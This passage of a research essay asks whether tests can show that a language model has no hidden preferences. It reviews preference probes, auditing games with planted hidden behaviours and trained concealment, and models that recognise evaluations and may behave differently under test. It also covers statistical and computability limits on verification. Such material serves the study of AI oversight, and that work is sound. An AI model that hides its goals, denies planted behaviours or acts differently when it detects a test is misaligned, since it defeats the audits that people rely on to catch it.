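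In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted their probes to the model's own choices instead. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, such as a maths problem and a piece of fiction, and let the model choose which to carry out. They used the choices to calculate a utility for each task, then trained a probe on 4,000 tasks to predict it. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe fitted to a separate model that only encodes the content of text did worse, so the probes weren't just recognising types of task.

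They then added the probe's direction to Gemma's internal activity at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. Varying the strength moved the chance of Gemma choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the network's choice can depend on what the probe reads. The intervention worked best at layer 23 and the probe at layer 32, so the layer where a value is easiest to read may not be the one where it most affects the choice.

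Gilg and colleagues also investigated whose values these were. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones under Gemma's usual assistant character, but 1.15 points above them when a prompt gave the model an evil character. A probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil character's choices with a correlation of 0.24, although the two characters' utilities had a correlation of −0.15. Adding the direction also steered the choices of all six other characters they tried, and it seemed to make the evil character's answers to open-ended questions more evil.

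The best reading is that the characters share some of the network's machinery for representing what the current character favours. A predictor without preferences of its own would find such machinery useful, just as a novelist needs to keep track of what each character wants. This could also explain the intervention, which may simply change the network's estimate of what the current character likes. If the network also had preferences of its own, one might expect probes trained across many characters to find a preference that all the characters share. Gilg and colleagues looked for this and found no clear sign of it. This is evidence against a single agent behind all the characters, but the study covered only seven characters and choices between tasks, which may not reveal preferences about the wider world.

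Both models had been through post-training. To run the equivalent experiment on a base model, testers could have it continue stories about many characters with conflicting tastes. They would then fit a probe to the characters' choices and look for anything it scores highly regardless of who is choosing. Almost everyone avoids pain and poverty, so a shared value would be evidence about the network only if it were stronger than what the characters themselves would feel. Testers could then alter that value and see whether the endings of unrelated stories changed together. Running the experiment before and after RL would show whether RL adds a shared value or only changes the assistant's values.

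Developers can make a probe unreliable by training a model against it. The *FAQ* asks them not to reward a model for scoring well on a probe that detects truthfulness, since the model may learn to score well without telling the truth. The same risk applies to a probe for preferences.

### Planting a behaviour for auditors to find

A test that finds no preference is informative only if it would probably have found one had it existed. Researchers can estimate this by giving a model a hidden behaviour and asking people or programs that don't know about it to investigate. In an auditing game that Samuel Marks and others ran in 2025, three of four teams discovered that the model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in its reward.

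*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which reports that result, replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the exercise many times. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or a wish to make users emotionally attached. Half the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and the others from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. The auditor, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

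| Auditor's tools and target models | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, all models | 35.5% |
| Varied raw-text prompts from a helper model, all models | 58.0% |
| The same, on models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession | 86.6% |
| Average over all tools, on models that learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession | 22.2% |

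The most successful tool has the model continue plain text with no chat format, which is also how one would test a base model. Another successful tool has the model write the user's lines. In one case, the planted behaviour was to give researchers from Anthropic only praise, and the model had learned to hide this when writing as the assistant. The auditor rarely discovered the behaviour in ordinary conversation, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts once it saw that the users the model invented kept claiming to work for Anthropic.

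Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity did less well. They helped on some of the easier models, and in one case a tool that splits internal activity into readable features raised the success rate from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. But on the models trained more strongly against confessing, the auditor did slightly worse with such tools than with conversation alone. A technique meant to make models more honest lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models began to admit to faults they didn't have. An auditor who saw only those confessions could have reported a preference that didn't exist.

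These rates can be used to calculate how much a failed search lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose that chance is 10% before the search, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. If the search would find a hidden behaviour, if there were one, 58% of the time, then finding nothing lowers the chance to 4.5%, compared with 8% for a search that would find it only 22% of the time.

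Even these figures may not apply to outcome preferences. Most of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery or invented citations, are habits that don't require a goal. The wish for emotional attachment is closer to an outcome preference, but the auditor found it easily because it showed in ordinary replies. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours trained in by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than those that develop gradually. For base models, one could create a useful positive control by training versions of a model to favour "yes" in their own stories by different small amounts, then running every test described above on each version. The weakest bias each test can detect would show how much a clean result on an ordinary base model means.

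Newer tools may do better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. Auditing agents were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model with this tool than without it. The tool also revealed cases where Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this, which would help in interpreting any outcome swap. In January 2026, Anthropic published another positive control, testing whether its pre-release audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly.

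Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but its team doesn't yet consider these methods reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for them is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could.

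The table lists the tests by the stage of training at which they apply.

| Test | Before RL | After RL | Run so far | What else could cause a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome swap | Yes | Yes | On seven instruction-tuned models, with no clear effect | Bias in the character or author; word associations |
| Endings of long texts | Yes | Yes | Proposal | Habits of storytelling |
| Errors that lean one way | Yes, using the odds of the next words | Yes, using stated probabilities | Proposal; the GPT-4 result concerns overall calibration | Test documents unlike the training text; an encouraging character |
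| Comparison of checkpoints | Yes | Yes | On o3 during RL | Better reading of the prompt |
| Soft prompts | Yes | Yes | On small base models and one small chat model | Unfamiliar text; a prompt that builds the behaviour |
| Probe followed by intervention | Yes, in principle | Yes | On post-trained models | A representation of what the character likes |
| Audit for hidden behaviours | Yes, with plain-text prompts | Yes | On post-trained models with planted behaviours | False confessions; quirks that imply no aim |

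## Could passing every test prove that there is no preference?

No, because tests cover only some of the inputs a network could receive, and a preference might show only on others. A mathematical proof could cover every input, but only for a precisely stated property of a particular network or design. Nobody has such a proof for a base model. Passing every test can still make a preference much less likely. How much less depends on how often those tests would detect a real preference.

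### A million clean trials

Suppose a tester samples a base model's output a million times at random and never finds a dangerous agent. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper limit on $p$ is the rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

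Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, because, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, the drug may still cause it. A million tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million.

Nordby's standard, the chance of guessing a text from its hash, is far stricter. The *FAQ* names SHA-256, a 256-bit hash, which a random guess matches about once in $2^{256} \approx 10^{77}$ attempts. To show by sampling that dangerous behaviour is equally rare, a tester would need more than $3 \times 10^{77}$ trials in which it never occurred. A computer running a billion trials a second since the Big Bang would have finished about $4 \times 10^{26}$.

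People are confident that the chance of guessing a hash is tiny because there are $2^{256}$ possible hashes and cryptographers know of no practical shortcut, not because anyone estimated the chance by sampling. Confidence in such a small probability has to come from understanding how something works. For a base model, it would have to come from an argument about training, with tests as a check on that argument.

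Much weaker claims are also hard to verify by sampling. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in 10,000 has a 36.8% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) notes that rare failures accumulate when a system is used at large scale. A model that writes a billion replies a day and fails on three in a million will fail 3,000 times a day.

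The bound applies only to the kind of prompt the tester sampled. Kaur points out that zero failures on one set of prompts doesn't limit the failure rate on another unless something connects the two. A bound from blind samples therefore doesn't carry over to the prompts that users choose. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) says that a published count of zero failures can be interpreted only if the developer also states how it chose the trials, which behaviour it was looking for and what error rate it would accept.

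A weak preference might affect every output slightly instead of a few outputs strongly. The tester would then need to measure the size of a shift instead of the rate of an event. With a million independent pairs of documents in the handwriting test, and the same variation between pairs as before, the tester could measure the average shift to within 0.001 in log-odds. A result of zero would rule out shifts larger than that, but not smaller ones.

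### What Rice's theorem rules out

A different approach would be to write a program that reads a network's code and weights and decides whether the network has a preference. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no such program can work for every possible system. The theorem applies to any property of what programs output for given inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

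Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever favours hospitals. For any program $M$, we could write a new program that runs $M$ and then favours hospitals in everything it writes. If $M$ never finishes, the new program never writes anything, so it doesn't favour hospitals. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether $M$ finishes. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

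*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) uses the theorem to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always satisfies a given standard. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next change.

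These results are about procedures that must work for every program. They don't rule out a proof about one particular program, just as mathematicians can prove that many individual programs finish. Melo and colleagues note that a fixed network whose input has $L$ bits can, in principle, be checked completely by trying all $2^L$ inputs. Their theorem depends on the program being arbitrary, and they conclude that developers should build systems from parts with known properties.

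Exhaustive checking is impossible in practice for a real language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of just ten tokens. The checker would also have to consider pairs of prompts, because a preference shows only when one compares outputs, such as the verdict when a hospital inherits and the verdict when a casino does. There are faster methods than trying every prompt, but Großmann cites results showing that verification is NP-hard even for simple feed-forward networks, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. For one idealised kind of transformer, the worst case is harder still. Großmann adds that these results describe worst cases and don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

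Restricted designs can be quite easy to verify. Suppose a program deletes the covering note from each handwriting report before the network reads it. Two versions of a report that differ only in the note then become identical, so the network must give "genuine" the same probability in both. This proof works for a network of any size and needs no testing. But it covers only reports where nothing except the note indicates who benefits, and it doesn't show what the network would do if it read the note.

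Melo and colleagues describe another such design, in which a judging program replaces every unacceptable output with an acceptable one. The whole system then provably meets the judging program's standard, whatever preferences the network may have. They also warn that running a verified model in a loop, as agents do, can bring back the undecidability, because the loop might run forever without producing an output to check. A fixed limit on the number of steps solves this particular problem.

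Base models also avoid the problem of self-modification, because their weights stay fixed during use. But developers do retrain them, and a proof about one checkpoint wouldn't automatically apply to the next.

Rice's theorem applies to Nordby's definition because the definition depends on what a system outputs for each possible input. It doesn't directly apply to the stricter internal standard, under which the network must represent an outcome as good, because, as Gumbau Mezquita notes, the theorem concerns what programs do, not how they are written. The internal standard is no easier to verify, because nobody has yet defined "represents as good" precisely enough to prove anything about it. For a real base model, this missing definition is a more immediate obstacle than any computability theorem.

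### Behaviour that somebody has hidden

Cryptographic results, including one in *The Alignment Trap* (2025), show that efficient testing cannot find some planted behaviours. This matters for an ordinary base model only if training could produce such a behaviour without anyone intending it.

Training seems unlikely to produce a preference that hides from tests, because a behaviour that never appears on the training text gets no corrections that would strengthen it, let alone disguise it. The model could still behave oddly on unfamiliar text. This would be hard to find because nobody has tried the right text, but a better search might find it.

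This is an unproven expectation about how training works. It also doesn't apply to a network from a source the buyer doesn't trust. In that case, passing even a very thorough set of tests wouldn't replace reliable records of who trained the network and on what data.

### Models that recognise a test

A model could have a preference and still pass every test if it can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently then. Many models can now recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The models rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family did best.

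Base models also have part of this ability. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used pairs of prompts that described the speaker as either a real user or an AI evaluator to find a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to this difference. In the base versions of OLMo 3, this direction helped to separate test questions from ordinary chats, and it did so better after supervised fine-tuning. At least 99% of the base models' outputs made no mention of being tested. The separation may show only that the models can distinguish two kinds of writing, since questions from an honesty test don't read like casual chats, and a good predictor has to notice such differences.

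The evidence is mixed on whether models act differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little connection with their behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

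Testers can't tell from a clean result whether a model has no preferences or is hiding one. If it has none, its results aren't misleading even when it recognises the test, because it has no preference to hide. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) states as a theorem that, when models can recognise evaluations and the number of tests is finite, good behaviour is compatible with more than one underlying disposition.

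Tests are most informative for models that can't recognise them, such as small base models and checkpoints from early in training. If one of these models shows no preference, the result is easier to trust, but it is weaker evidence about the capable models that people worry about. Testers can make results from capable models more trustworthy by making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary text. This is easier with a base model, because a passage of a novel with an outcome swapped looks much like any other passage.

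### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that, before an audit, the probability that a model has a certain preference is $p$. The audit detects the preference, if it is there, with probability $q_1$, and raises a false alarm about a model without it with probability $q_0$. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a clean audit is

$$P(\text{preference} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p\,(1-q_1)}{p\,(1-q_1) + (1-p)(1-q_0)}.$$

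With illustrative values of $p = 10\%$, $q_1 = 80\%$ and $q_0 = 10\%$, a clean audit lowers the probability that the model has a preference from 10% to $0.02/(0.02+0.81) = 2.4\%$. A second clean audit, with new prompts and a new auditor, lowers it to 0.5%, provided that the second audit's chance of detection doesn't depend on the first result.

This condition fails when models recognise the test. Suppose that half of the models with the preference recognise the audit every time and behave exactly like a model without it. The auditor then flags those models only by false alarm, 10% of the time, and repeating the audit doesn't help find them.

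| Clean audits | No model recognises the audit | Half of those with the preference do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 6.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 5.3% |
| Unlimited | Approaches 0% | Approaches 5.3% |

In the right-hand column, the first few audits rule out nearly all the models that don't hide their preferences, so later audits of the same kind add almost nothing. A different kind of test, such as one that examines internal activity, would help more if it caught the models that the audits miss.

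The value of a clean result depends on the gap between $q_1$ and $q_0$. In Kaur's example, a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against both unsafe and safe models, so finding nothing would be no evidence that a model is safe. Forced-choice tests may have the same weakness if nearly every capable assistant's answers fit a consistent ranking, whether or not the network has preferences.

Testers can estimate $q_1$ with planted behaviours, and the hidden-behaviour audits described earlier succeeded between about 20% and almost 90% of the time. Kaur warns that this estimate will be too high if the real target recognises the audit and the models with planted behaviours didn't. The false-alarm rate is even harder to measure, because it requires models already known to have no preference, which is what the tests are supposed to establish for base models.

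### One counterexample

Nordby says in the *FAQ* that small experiments can't prove that future language models will be goal agnostic, but that evidence in the opposite direction "would be a huge update". This is because Nordby's claim covers every input, and passing a test confirms it only for the inputs tested. One reliable case of a base model steering towards an outcome across contexts, with nothing in the text to explain it, would contradict the claim.

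A larger model may have abilities that a smaller one lacks, including the ability to recognise a test, so finding no preference in a small model is weak evidence that a large one has none. Finding a preference in a small model wouldn't prove that large models have preferences either, but it would undermine the argument, used for models of all sizes, that pretraining corrects every stray preference before it becomes established.

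A counterexample would be strong evidence of a preference only if false alarms were rare. In the audit above, an alarm raises the probability of a preference from 10% to only 47%, because most models don't have the preference and their false alarms are about as common as correct detections. If better controls reduced the false alarm rate to one in a thousand, the same alarm would raise the probability to 99%. For a base model, those controls would have to rule out the character, the wording and the habits of the training text as explanations.

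A failure isn't always stronger evidence than a clean record. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, 1% and 0.5%, in a test with 520 prompts. A clean record is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. A record with one failure is still about 7 times as likely at the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. Nordby's asymmetry holds because the claim is that something practically never happens. Someone who claimed only that a model seldom favours one outcome should expect an occasional failure and could learn a good deal from a clean record.

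### Meanings of "verified"

When someone says that a model has been verified to have no preferences, they could mean at least three different things.

| Meaning | What it could establish | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A stated property holds for every permitted input | The definition of the property, and a deployed system that matches the one in the proof |
| Statistical bound | A stated behaviour is rarer, or a shift smaller, than some limit | Independent trials that resemble the cases of interest, and a test able to detect the behaviour |
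| Structured safety argument | The remaining risk is low enough for a particular use | Every step in the argument, including judgements that nobody can measure directly |

Only a proof can cover all inputs, but it leaves uncertainty about whether its assumptions hold. The main theorem about LawZero's Predictor is a correct inequality, but nobody knows how to compute two of the numbers in it. Großmann raises the same concern about Guaranteed Safe AI, a broader proposal to combine a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe and a program that checks one against the other. Its guarantees would be only as good as the model and the specification.

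A statistical bound needs fewer assumptions about how the network works, but it describes only the behaviour someone chose to measure. Testers could verify that fewer than 3 in a million of these stories end with the model helping an AI escape. That result wouldn't prove that the model doesn't care whether the AI escapes, because a model could care without showing it in those stories.

Engineers who need to rule out very rare failures usually rely on a structured argument, often called a safety case. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, gives the example of commercial aviation, where designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this from flight hours alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Manufacturers therefore have to argue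 from the design and from tests of its parts. Navaie doesn't propose the same target for AI, because the field lacks aviation's long records and its understanding of how systems fail.

Someone arguing that a base model is safe might start by pointing out that training on existing text doesn't reward steering. They would then have to show that the developers didn't choose the final version by how well it performed with live users, report the results of several kinds of test along with their detection rates, and state what people may use the model for. A critic could challenge any of these steps. The argument wouldn't prove that the network has no preferences, but readers could see where a mistake could have occurred and how serious it would be.

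The strength of evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose releasing a model with the preference would be 100 times as bad as delaying a harmless one. Kaur's decision rule allows release only when the odds against the preference are at least 100 to 1. In the audit example, one clean audit gives odds of about 40 to 1 and two give about 180 to 1, so two are enough. If half of the models with the preference can detect the audit, the odds never rise above 18 to 1, and the developer would need some other kind of evidence before release.

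Outsiders seldom check a developer's claim that a model has no preferences, whatever the developer means by it. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central result. The sample is small and only one person classified the papers. Still, an argument based on detection rates and training records is hard to rely on when only the developer has seen them.
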